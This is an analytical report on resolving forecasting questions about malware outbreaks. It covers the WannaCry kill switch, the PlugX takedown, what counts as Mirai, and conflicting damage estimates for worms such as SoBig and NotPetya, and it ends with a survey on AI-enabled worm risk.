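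Whatever the check was for, the authors could have stopped new infections on most machines by registering the domain themselves, but its purpose matters for judging what they knew. If they built it as a kill switch, they left it unused for seven hours while the worm hit hospitals, whereas if they built it to avoid sandboxes, they may not have realised it could stop the worm.

### How many infections the kill switch prevented

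Kryptos Logic estimated that in about two weeks the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". WannaCry contacted the kill-switch domain only when it started running, either after getting into a machine or after an infected machine restarted. The company therefore estimated the number of machines behind each IP address from its daily contacts, assuming one to three restarts a day. It also tried to filter out attacks on its servers and visits by curious people.

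After filtering, about 727,000 addresses remained, some with tens of thousands of contacts a day. Kryptos Logic thought they represented two to three million machines that WannaCry had entered without encrypting anything. If so, the 14 to 16 million infections average between five and eight per machine. The title of the company's post calls these infections "averted ransoms", which is misleading because repeated infections of the same computer would not each have led to a separate ransom.

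In a follow-up that December, Kryptos Logic (2017) reported that the number of contacts had grown to about 900 million and explained that this was not the number of systems protected. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that only about 400 million computers were running Windows 8 or earlier, the versions that WannaCry could plausibly infect, so 900 million systems could not have been protected.

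Kryptos Logic has also given conflicting figures for the damage before the kill switch. In its May post, the company said that WannaCry disrupted "a few hundred thousand" systems, but its head told Congress that one to two million may have been affected. Halstead and Righetti use a figure of about 230,000.

Even a perfect count of contacts wouldn't show how many machines WannaCry would have infected without the kill switch. The number could be higher than the count, because each copy that quit would otherwise have attacked other machines. It could also be lower, because people notice when a worm encrypts their files, and they disconnect and patch their computers. When a copy quit, the machine looked healthy, so its owner had no reason to patch it and the worm could get in again. Some of the reinfections in the estimate probably happened only because the kill switch worked.

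Halstead and Righetti also tried extrapolating from the worm's speed. They started with 230,000 infections after seven hours and assumed that the number would keep doubling every 1.2 hours.

| Extra hours without a kill switch | Infections in the simple model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 737,000 |
| 6 | 8 million |
| 10 | 78 million |
| 13 | 444 million |

They warn that the model is unreliable. Growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of targets, and defenders would have responded. The last row also assumes that nobody had installed the patch, which Microsoft had released two months earlier.

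Another weakness of the model is that it requires the outbreak to have started with about 4,000 infected machines, since seven hours allows fewer than six doublings at 1.2 hours each. If the outbreak started with only a few, it must have grown much faster at first and was already slowing when Hutchins registered the domain. Extending the same pace for another 13 hours would then greatly exaggerate the spread.

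The kill switch probably protected over a million machines, but nobody can defend a figure as precise as 14 to 16 million. Forecasters could reasonably be asked how many contacts the domain received in a month, but if they were asked how many infections the registration prevented, the answer would depend on which model the judge preferred.

### An abandoned worm for seven dollars

Hutchins could stop new copies of WannaCry but could not remove existing ones, whereas the outsiders who took over PlugX could do both on many machines.

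PlugX, which dates from 2008, is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. In 2020, a Chinese hacking group called Mustang Panda released a version that spread on USB sticks, probably to collect files from computers with no internet connection. A user who opened an infected stick saw what looked like a link to the drive. When the user clicked it, the worm displayed the files as usual and copied itself to the computer. It then checked every 30 seconds for other sticks to infect.

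Computers infected with PlugX checked a fixed IP address for commands, but Mustang Panda had stopped using that address by September 2023. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how their employer, the French security company Sekoia, took it over for $7. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

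Over six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server. SecurityWeek reported this as roughly 2.5 million infected machines, but PlugX sent no identifier to tell machines apart, and many had probably changed address. Only 90,000 to 100,000 addresses appeared on a typical day, so Aimé and Meslay called the network "essentially a small botnet".

Sekoia suspects that Mustang Panda gave up the server because the worm had spread so widely that the group could no longer manage the infected machines. This is a guess, since the group has never explained itself. Aimé and Meslay also knew of three other servers for the worm and weren't sure what had happened to them.

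PlugX didn't check commands for a digital signature, so whoever held the address could send orders to every computer that contacted it. Sekoia bought the address for $7, and it or any other buyer could have used the botnet for spying or ransomware.

### How governments removed PlugX

Mustang Panda had built a self-delete command into PlugX. Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from the server could trigger it, and that the same reply worked on every infected computer. The command left USB sticks infected, so a cleaned computer could be reinfected from its owner's stick.

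Aimé and Meslay also designed a program that would clean both the computer and any infected USB stick plugged into it at the time. This method was much more intrusive, because it moved and deleted files on somebody else's drive. Neither method could reach an unplugged stick or a computer that was never online. They concluded that the way PlugX spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

Sekoia worried about the legal consequences of sending commands to strangers' computers, so it left the decision to governments and built a website where officials could select networks in their own country and start the removal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infections and 22 showed interest in removal, but only ten went ahead, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. These countries mostly used the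 simpler self-delete command. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or almost 11 per address. Some addresses may have had many infected computers behind them, or the same computers may have been repeatedly reinfected.

The United States ran its part of the operation under nine court warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. An FBI agent sets out the legal basis in the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the last of them. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge authorise a remote search of computers outside the court's district if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers and the damaged computers are in at least five districts. The FBI treated the malware as evidence and as an instrument of the crime, so it could "seize" PlugX by deleting it. It had cited the same rule against Emotet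 in Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (2021).

French police had access to the server by then, and the FBI worked through them. The FBI first requested each infected machine's IP address, then sent the self-delete command only to machines in the United States. It had tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect legitimate files.

The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Some machines probably used several addresses, so the operation may have cleaned more than a tenth of those infected. But in December 2024, after almost four months of removals, the FBI told the court that "numerous" American computers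 still had PlugX.

### Who could stop the copies

In the table below, stopping a worm means stopping many copies remotely. Whether this is possible can change during an outbreak and can differ between copies of the same worm.

| Who could stop it | Case | How | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Xerox PARC worm | A stop message built into the program | 100 crashed computers |
| The author or anyone else | WannaCry before Hutchins registered the domain | Registering the domain | Encrypted files, and machines that couldn't reach the domain |
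| Only the author | Conficker, after its last update in 2009 | A signed file, which the author never sent | Millions of infected machines |
| Only outsiders | PlugX on computers that contacted Sekoia's server | The worm's own self-delete command | Infected USB sticks |
| Nobody | PlugX on USB sticks and offline computers | None, so owners had to clean each one | Copies that could start new infections |

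A worm's authors may still be able to stop it even when outsiders are the ones who do. WannaCry's authors could have registered the kill-switch domain at any time in the first seven hours. No one has reported that they tried to stop the worm, and they may have been content to let it spread, so Hutchins's success is not evidence that they had lost control of it.

Mustang Panda gave up the address of its PlugX server before Sekoia bought it, which is better evidence of lost control than the later removals. The removals add little, and might even suggest that the group had good control for as long as it held the server, since they used the group's own command.

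For seven hours, nobody knew that registering a domain would stop WannaCry, and even Hutchins didn't know this when he registered it. Shoch and Hupp, by contrast, knew about their stop message before they needed it. One could argue that software was never out of control if a stranger could stop it for the price of a domain name. This is right about the machines the shutdown reached, but much less convincing about the seven hours before, because a way to stop the worm was no help while nobody knew about it.

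Outsiders also relied on flaws that a more careful author could have avoided. WannaCry's authors could have left out the check, and Mustang Panda could have required a signature, as Conficker's author did. A successful shutdown is therefore weak evidence that people could stop the next worm, even a very similar one.

A takeover can also change who has control. Once Sekoia held the address, Mustang Panda could no longer use it to command the infected computers. This put the worm further beyond its creators' control, but also made it less dangerous.

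If a forecasting question is about the creators' control, the judge should look for something the creators did, such as sending a stop message that failed or giving up their server, rather than let a shutdown by outsiders settle it. If the question is about anyone's control, a shutdown should count only for the copies it reached, and only while it lasts. Stuxnet's stop date didn't depend on keeping servers online, but attackers could have undone the WannaCry shutdown by taking a few servers offline, so it would be sensible to wait 30 days before resolving the question.

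On 12 June 2017, a month after Hutchins registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain, the question of whether anyone had stopped the worm from encrypting files on newly infected machines that could reach the domain should have resolved as yes. But the question of whether it had stopped spreading should have resolved as no, because it was still breaking into unpatched computers that December.

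## Deciding what counts as the same malware: Mirai after its source code was released

In September 2016, Mirai's author published its source code, and other people used it to build dozens of new versions. How large Mirai became, how long it lasted and whether it took down Twitter all depend on which of those versions count as Mirai. The same question mattered little for WannaCry, because the version that somebody released with a changed domain barely spread.

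### How Mirai got into cameras and routers

Mirai infected cheap internet-connected devices, mostly security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Many of them let anyone on the internet log in through Telnet, an old text-based service, with the factory's user name and password. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe how it spread:

1. An infected device sent probes to random addresses, looking for Telnet.
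2. When a device answered, the bot tried ten pairs of user name and password, picked at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, the bot sent the victim's address and password to a report server.
4. A separate program, the loader, logged in to the victim, checked what kind of system it was and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
5. The new bot deleted its own file, disguised its name, killed any competing malware and shut down the login services. It then began scanning and waited for orders.

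Mirai's bots found victims, and the loader infected them. Mirai still spread much like a worm, but its operator could have stopped new infections by switching off the loader, an option Morris did not have.

If the bots were equally likely to try any pair on the list, a device that accepted only one of the 62 pairs would survive about five visits in six. Hundreds of thousands of bots were scanning, so this gave little protection. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the journalist Brian Krebs warned on his website, KrebsOnSecurity (2016), that another bot could reinfect it within minutes.

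### The fingerprint in its scans

A shortcut in Mirai's scanner made the malware unusually easy to recognise. When a computer opens a connection, it sends a sequence number, normally chosen at random from about 4.3 billion, and the other side replies with that number plus one. Mirai used the target's own address as the sequence number, so it could recognise replies to its probes without keeping a list of the addresses it had tried.

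Antonakakis and colleagues looked for these probes in seven months of records from a network telescope covering 4.7 million addresses. The telescope received 370 billion packets. About 86 packets should have had a matching number by chance, but the researchers found 116.2 billion. Before Mirai appeared, they had seen only three addresses send such packets, and one belonged to a security organisation that regularly scans the internet.

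The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, over 90 times the peak number scanning at once. Because devices change address, the researchers counted only the addresses scanning at the start of each hour.

By that count, Mirai started on 1 August 2016 with 834 devices in its first minute, and had 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The researchers give a doubling time of 75 minutes, which seems to be an average over the whole 20 hours, since growing from one device to 64,500 takes 16 doublings. Growth was much slower than that after the first ten minutes, when the botnet took almost 20 hours to grow sixfold, or about eight hours per doubling. A single address had scanned the internet for two hours that morning, so Mirai's creators probably collected a list of victims before infecting them all at once.

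Mirai then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Three networks in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil accounted for about 30% of the decline from September to February. One of them, Telefónica Colombia, lost 98.5% of its bots. The researchers suspect that some network operators took action against Mirai.

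### How the researchers told the botnets apart

The telescope count covers every device with the fingerprint, regardless of who controlled it. To find out how many botnets there were, Antonakakis and colleagues needed samples of the malware. Some came from honeypots, which are decoys that invite infection, and the rest came from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. They treated a sample as Mirai if it contained any of the text strings in the published source code, which gave them 1,028 samples.

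The samples contained 48 different password lists, with 371 passwords between them, and 67 command-and-control domain names. The researchers used internet address records to link domains that had led to the same servers. They found 33 clusters that shared no servers, which suggests several independent operators, though they couldn't prove that each cluster had a different operator.

Another method gave a different number of Mirai botnets. Akamai, a company that protects websites from attacks, ran a program that posed as a bot and recorded orders from 484 servers. The researchers grouped these servers by the orders they sent and got 93 clusters, so even excellent data did not produce a single count.

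### What followed the release of the code

On 30 September 2016, nine days after a Mirai attack on Krebs's website, Paras Jha, one of Mirai's three creators, posted its source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai. He wrote that he usually controlled up to 380,000 bots, but that the number had fallen to about 300,000 after internet providers began cleaning up.

In his post, Jha said he had made his money and that too many people were now watching. Krebs suspected that Jha released the code because he didn't want to be the only person who had it if the police searched his computer. Jha later pleaded guilty to posting the code and to hiding or destroying evidence. The US attorney for Alaska said the release created "plausible deniability" (quoted in Digital Guardian's *Mirai IoT Botnet Co-Authors Plead Guilty*). The plea makes Krebs's explanation the most convincing.

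Other people started using the code within days. The best-known count of Mirai bots comes from *How the Grinch Stole IoT* (2016), a post by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Level 3. The team had found 213,000 bots before the release and, according to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), 493,000 about two weeks after it.

It is doubtful that Mirai really more than doubled in that time. The telescope recorded no comparable jump in October. Computerworld explains that Level 3 counted the addresses that contacted known command-and-control servers. A passage quoted by Karas (2016) in *Hacked DVRs Surge To 400,000* shows that Level 3 reached 493,000 by adding 280,000 bots from the new botnets to the original 213,000. If a camera moved from Jha's botnet to a rival's, the sum could include it twice.

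The two counts also differ on where the devices were. Level 3 found 29% of them in the United States, which wasn't among the ten most infected countries in the telescope's data for 21 September. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) reports a third count, of 72,000 addresses in 12 hours, from sensors that detected only some of the bots.

Cameras probably moved between botnets often, because the new botnets competed for the same devices. Mirai already killed rival malware, and a sample from the day before the source code's release did so more aggressively. Operators also attacked each other directly. Of the 484 servers that Akamai monitored, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

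On 21 October, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and cut many people off from Twitter and Netflix. Most people remember Mirai for this attack, but Thiessen and O'Brien of the Associated Press report that prosecutors didn't think Mirai's creators were responsible. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attack to a different cluster of servers from the one behind the attack on Krebs. They also found Mirai's fingerprint in 71% of the addresses in a sample from the Dyn attack, compared with 96% in the Krebs attack, so other malware may have taken part.

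In late November, a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. This version caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, and infections through the same flaw brought Mirai to its peak of 600,000 devices. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically, and its patch probably explains much of the decline that followed.

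The peak therefore came about two months after Jha released the code, and he had no known part in it. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* dates the peak to September 2016 and puts it at over 600,000 infected devices, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the original botnet was twice as large as it was.

### The authors stopped, but Mirai didn't

According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, the creators' involvement with the original Mirai ended with the release of the code. Jha and one of his associates then built another botnet. From December 2016 to February 2017, they infected over 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used them to generate fake clicks on advertisements.

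In September 2018, a judge in Alaska sentenced Mirai's three creators to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. They also had to keep helping the FBI with its investigations, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*. They could help catch other operators but couldn't control those operators' bots. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), by 2020 the same judge was handling a case against people who had built the Satori botnet on Mirai's code.

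Arresting the newer operators hasn't ended the lineage either. In August 2025, the U.S. Justice Department (2025) charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire. The police seized its servers, and rival botnets, including Aisuru, quickly took over its devices.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Aisuru descends from the code that Jha released. By October 2025, Aisuru had about 300,000 devices, no more than Mirai had in September 2016, but its attacks were far larger. Mirai's 2016 attack on Krebs reached about 620 billion bits a second, a record at the time. On 6 October 2025, Aisuru's operators sent 29.6 trillion bits a second to a test server, almost 48 times as much.

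Aisuru also differs from Mirai in much of its code and in how it spreads. *The Most Powerful Ever?*, by the Chinese security company XLab, describes new encryption and a new format for messages between the bots and their servers. XLab reports that Aisuru's operators mostly used software flaws to infect devices. In April 2025, they also broke into the server that supplied updates to Totolink routers, and quickly gained over 100,000 devices.

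Kimwolf appeared in October 2025 and mainly infected Android TV boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* argues that Aisuru's operators built it. Apps that installed the two botnets carried the same signing certificate, in the name of "John Dinglebert Dinglenut VIII VanSack Smith". XLab considered whether someone else had bought or stolen Aisuru's code, but new Aisuru samples still reported to one of the group's old servers, which an outsider with only the code would have had no reason to use.

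XLab thinks the group first reused Aisuru's code on Android devices, then redesigned it because security products detected Aisuru too easily. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) calls Kimwolf a variant of Aisuru, so the two sources don't quite agree on whether Kimwolf is a new program.

In December 2025, XLab took over one of Kimwolf's domains and saw 1.83 million addresses contact it in a day. Kimwolf's operators then moved their bots to new servers, and XLab's daily count fell to about 200,000. This 89% drop nearly met the 90% clean-up test suggested for Conficker, but it happened because the bots had stopped contacting XLab's domain. In January 2026, KrebsOnSecurity still put Kimwolf at more than two million devices.

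Other people seized Kimwolf's domains at least three times that winter. The operators responded by storing their server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can delete. In March 2026, police in the United States, Canada and Germany targeted the servers and suspected operators of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Akamai estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf together contained one to four million devices. Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

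Nobody can neatly divide the attack records between the two botnets. XLab suspects that Kimwolf took part in, or even led, many of the attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru. Counts of attack orders also differ widely. XLab recorded 1.7 billion from Kimwolf in three days in November 2025, while the U.S. Department of Justice alleges "more than 25,000" in total. XLab and the department must have counted different things, perhaps single orders in one case and whole attacks in the other.

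### Three ways to decide what is Mirai

A judge could count a program as Mirai if it contains Mirai's code, if its scans carry Mirai's fingerprint, or if the same people run it.

Shared code is the natural test of whether a malware lineage has survived, since it can be traced through any number of owners, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), from the security company Fortinet, describes a botnet, active since July 2026, that reuses Mirai's code for flooding targets with traffic. Its developers added encrypted communications, a tool for stealing passwords and exploits for at least ten known flaws. Evooo1Bot can accurately be called both a previously unreported family, as Fortinet does, and Mirai-based, as Poireault (2026) does in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*.

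A program can also derive from two others. One of the first new versions of Mirai, in October 2016, combined it with code from Gafgyt, an older botnet program that also guessed default passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues describe Mirai itself as an evolution of Gafgyt, with a password list that includes most of Gafgyt's. If any resemblance were enough to make one program a version of another, Mirai would count as a version of Gafgyt.

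The fingerprint is much better for measuring size, because researchers can count devices without capturing a sample from each. It is also objective, because the test is whether the sequence number matches the address. But an author can remove the fingerprint by rewriting a small part of the scanner, and anyone can copy it into an unrelated program. It also gives no information about devices that a botnet gains without scanning. Totolink's routers fetched Aisuru themselves, and Kimwolf spread to devices inside home networks, where a network telescope can't observe traffic.

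Testing for a shared operator is the right choice for a question about the creators' control, but it is also the hardest test to apply, because operators hide. Antonakakis and colleagues could group servers but couldn't name the people behind them. The test also needs a limit, because applying it to everything Jha operated would include his advertising botnet, which people would not normally call Mirai.

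The choice of test changes the answers to quite ordinary questions:

| Question | Shared code | Shared fingerprint | Original operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Mirai have more than 400,000 devices at once in 2016? | Yes, almost certainly, since the new versions in November used the released code | Yes, about 600,000 | No, at most 380,000 by Jha's own account |
| Did Mirai cut people off from Twitter in October 2016? | Yes | Yes, though only 71% of the sampled addresses matched | No, according to prosecutors |
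| Was Mirai still running in late February 2017? | Yes | Yes, on about 100,000 devices | No |
| Did Mirai have more than a million devices in December 2025? | Yes if Kimwolf counts, probably no if only Aisuru does | Unknown without a new telescope count | No |

The similar totals for February 2017 could easily mislead, because they count different things. The fingerprint gives about 100,000 devices that people other than Jha and his associate controlled at one moment. Following Jha to his next botnet gives over 100,000, but this total covers every device the pair infected over three months with different malware.

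The last row depends on whether Kimwolf counts as Mirai. XLab's account of a redesign supports leaving it out, while KrebsOnSecurity's description of it as a variant supports including it. News reports may not settle this. SecurityWeek's *‘Kimwolf’ Android Botnet Ensnares 1.8 Million Devices* calls Aisuru "TurboMirai-class" and says only that Kimwolf "appears linked" to it. If the question were about Aisuru's operators instead of Mirai's, Kimwolf would clearly count, but a judge who added its devices to Aisuru's would count some twice, because XLab found both botnets on some of the same devices.

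A question about size should therefore specify the fingerprint and who will measure it. One such question is "Will Merit Network's telescope see more than 50,000 addresses scanning with Mirai's fingerprint at the start of any hour in June 2027?" A question about survival should specify which organisation's label will decide whether a sample is Mirai, and whether a program that reuses only part of the code counts. Otherwise, judges could disagree about whether Evooo1Bot alone means that Mirai has survived.

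### Whether publishing code is losing control

Jha deliberately gave up control of Mirai's code by publishing it, probably to protect himself. Softpedia suggests that he hoped other people's botnets would help to hide his.

But Jha could not recall his code after publishing it, just as Morris could not recall his worm. When somebody used Jha's code against Deutsche Telekom two months later, a victim would have noticed no difference if it had escaped instead of being given away. This is a good reason to treat publication as a loss of control if the question is what creators are able to stop, but not if the question is about software that spreads against its creators' wishes, because Jha invited others to use his code.

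He may also have lost bots he meant to keep. Publishing the code didn't hand them over, but his botnet was the largest only until about mid-October, when two newer ones overtook it. The address records show the decline but not the reason. Rivals may have used his own program to take his devices, or he may have abandoned them.

Mirai was never beyond everyone's control. The code on the forum infected nothing by itself. Each new botnet needed somebody to set up a loader and a command-and-control server, and that person could then direct the bots. Conficker, by contrast, kept infecting machines for years after its author stopped sending orders.

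A resolution rule about software "beyond its creators' control" should specify whether deliberate publication counts. Without such a clause, the question would arguably have resolved as yes on 30 September 2016, when Jha had only posted the source code on a forum and still controlled about 300,000 bots.

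## Using damage estimates as thresholds

People often judge an outbreak by its cost because the number of infected machines shows little about harm. Stuxnet's stray copies, for example, were mostly harmless. Rules for AI use costs too. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53, which makes leading AI companies publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm. OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. Both thresholds are for judging risks in advance. To settle a question about a past outbreak, a judge needs an estimate of its actual cost, and published estimates for the same worm can differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

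### How far apart the published figures are

The court put the cost of the Morris worm at $200 to over $53,000 per site. To calculate a total, we would also need to know how many sites were near each end of that range. If the worm had hit 500 sites, to use an illustrative number, the total could be anywhere from $100,000 to over $26 million. Most of this would have been staff time and lost computing, since the worm destroyed no data.

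Estimates of the damage caused by Melissa, a 1999 email worm, differ widely. Its author accepted in a plea agreement that it had caused more than $80 million in damage. Another source that Halstead and Righetti found puts the damage at over $1 billion in 2012 dollars but gives no calculation. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

The figures for SoBig, a 2003 email worm that used infected computers to send spam, are even further apart. According to Halstead and Righetti, speakers and sources in one hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003), put the damage between $500 million and $30 billion.

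The low figure matches the one in *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*. Pethia directed the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations respond to computer attacks. He took the figure from press reports, and it covered only the latest variant, Sobig.F. Several of the high figures come from mi2g, a British security firm. Redmond Channel Partner's *Sobig Damage Estimate Increased* (2003) reports that mi2g added almost $1.5 billion to its total in under two days, while some other firms said the worm had slowed down. A later post on the NANOG mailing list, which network operators use, gives mi2g's total as $37.1 billion and calls the firm "not necessarily well respected".

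| Damage from SoBig | When published | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over $500 million (Sobig.F only) | 2003 | Press reports, cited by Pethia |
| $5.59 billion | August 2003 | mi2g |
| $7.05 billion | Less than two days later | mi2g |
| $30 billion | November 2003 | Highest figure in the congressional hearing |
| $37.1 billion | By June 2004 | mi2g |
| $65 billion | 2024 | A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer |

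### Why the estimates disagree

Nobody outside mi2g could check its figures, because it never published its model. Halstead and Righetti cite critics who argued that the firm had a reason to exaggerate, since big numbers attracted journalists and customers. Three comparisons suggest that its figures were far too high:

- They imply that the yearly cost of major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of US organisations, the CSI/FBI survey, found a 1.6-fold rise over the same period.
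- mi2g put the cost of another email worm, Mimail, at $11.5 billion. Halstead and Righetti list about 21,000 infected systems, which works out at nearly $550,000 each.
- Its total for SoBig is three quarters of what Weaver and Paxson estimated for the worst worm they could plausibly imagine hitting the United States. They put that at $50 billion, as Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reports.

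Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more.

Repetition makes weak figures look stronger. One writer on the Information Security News mailing list complained that Congress was listening to an expert who was just citing other experts. Estimates of WannaCry's cost have been repeated in the same way. Different publications give $4 billion and $8 billion and attribute both figures to Cyence, a cyber insurance company, but Halstead and Righetti couldn't find the original estimate or any calculation. A case study from Columbia SIPA (2022) also gives about $4 billion. A judge who saw the $4 billion figure in several places could easily mistake it for several independent estimates.

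Johansmeyer's dataset has a different problem because he uses the higher figure when sources disagree. He does this to show that cyber risk is lower than many people argue, even on the high estimates. That makes sense for his argument, but it makes the dataset a poor way to check whether a worm passed a threshold.

Even a detailed estimate made in good faith can overstate the damage to the economy if it counts every company's loss in full. When a worm shuts down a shipping company, some customers switch to a rival, which receives much of the lost revenue. Other customers wait, and the company makes those sales a few months later.

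Extrapolating from a few victims adds another error, because costs don't rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to close once a worm has disabled a tenth of its computers, and losing the rest would then add much less than nine times the cost of losing the first tenth. A per-machine estimate from a small outbreak therefore tends to be too high for a large one.

### What NotPetya cost

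NotPetya has the best-documented costs of any worm. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released it through accounting software that most companies operating in Ukraine used for their taxes. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries, then spread across their networks worldwide.

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and over 4,500 news articles for victims. The eight listed companies they found with usable data reported losses totalling $1.8 billion. Merck ($670 million), FedEx ($400 million) and Maersk ($300 million) account for three quarters of that total.

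Crosignani and colleagues then looked for losses among 233 customers of the eight companies. They compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of similar companies that had no such supplier. The customers' yearly profits, as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. They convert this into $7.3 billion of lost profit, about four times the direct losses, and report the same ratio in the 2023 journal version. They found no clear effect on the eight companies' suppliers.

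The two parts add up to $9.1 billion, but the larger part is much less certain than the smaller. The 1.3-point estimate has a standard error of 0.6, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* describes what seems to be an earlier draft of the same study, in which customers' losses were twice as high.

The comparison can also overstate the loss to the economy. Suppose that one of Maersk's customers loses $10 million in profit and a rival in the comparison group gains $10 million. The economy has lost nothing, but the gap between the two companies' profits has grown by $20 million. The figures for direct losses can overstate the economy's loss too. Besides its total, the only figure given for the German company Beiersdorf is 35 million euros of sales that were delayed until the next quarter.

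But the study leaves out governments, hospitals, unlisted companies and every company in Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti adjust for Ukraine's share of infections and its lower incomes, and estimate the damage at about $17 billion.

They also try a separate method, which starts from Ukrainian figures:

1. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million.
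2. Dividing this by an estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine gives about $1,100 per infection.
3. Halstead and Righetti raise this cost for richer countries in proportion to income per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, so they count a German infection as 17 times as costly.
4. They multiply each country's cost by a rough number of infections there and add up the results, which gives $2.6 billion.

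This method avoids the problem of sales that move to rivals, but its inputs are weak. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". The estimate of 500,000 infections comes from an anonymous expert who extrapolated from the companies he had helped.

| Estimate of NotPetya's cost | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that eight companies reported | $1.8 billion | Direct losses, mostly outside Ukraine |
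| Scaled up from Ukrainian figures | $2.6 billion | All affected countries |
| Crosignani and colleagues, in 2017 dollars | $9.1 billion | The eight companies and their customers |
| The same, in 2026 dollars | $12.4 billion | The eight companies and their customers |
| Halstead and Righetti's adjustment for Ukraine | $17 billion | All affected countries |

Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the adjusted study and settle on roughly $10 billion, although they also give a range of $3 billion to $10 billion. The press had already used the $10 billion figure for years. It came from Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, who published no calculation, so its agreement with their estimate is only weak support for either.

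Crosignani and colleagues' study omits Ukraine, which is useful for a question about control. NotPetya's makers were aiming at Ukraine, so the study mostly measures damage from their failure to confine the worm. A total that included Ukraine would also count the damage they intended.

Any dollar total also understates the harm to poorer victims. Losing $1,000 usually harms a Ukrainian more than a German, as Halstead and Righetti point out.

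### What WannaCry cost

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they made their own, of $1 billion to $4 billion.

For the upper end, they assume that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. That is probably too high, because NotPetya wiped whole disks while WannaCry mainly encrypted data files. They multiply $17,000 per infection by 230,000 infections and get about $4 billion. Dividing their $10 billion by 664,000 NotPetya infections actually gives about $15,000 per infection, but this only lowers the result to $3.5 billion.

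The number of infections matters much more. At $17,000 each, the one to two million systems in Kryptos Logic's testimony to Congress would mean $17 billion to $34 billion in damage. The $4 billion figure is therefore an upper limit only if the count of 230,000 is right.

The lower end is based on a study that estimated that WannaCry cost hospitals in the English National Health Service (NHS) about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from this to the whole health service and then to the world, and get around $1 billion, but they have little confidence in the result. In a footnote, they try a simpler method, which assumes that the worm cost the world economy the same share as it cost the NHS. This method gives $4.4 billion if they start from the same £6 million, and $68 billion if they start from the British health department's own estimate of £92 million.

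Scaling up losses from one hospital system, the NHS, therefore gives totals from $1 billion to $68 billion, depending on which costs the estimate includes and how it scales them. The higher totals are hard to believe because the NHS was one of the worst-hit known victims, and most of the world economy was probably hit less hard.

### How likely people thought a $10 billion worm was

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about future worms. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, eight of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, only four of them experts.

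The survey asked about worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Respondents first assumed that AI would not improve further. They then imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit gives an attacker extensive control of a machine without its user doing anything, and works on more than ten million systems. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI models and that the models would have no safeguards.

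| Median answer for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, AI scenario | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
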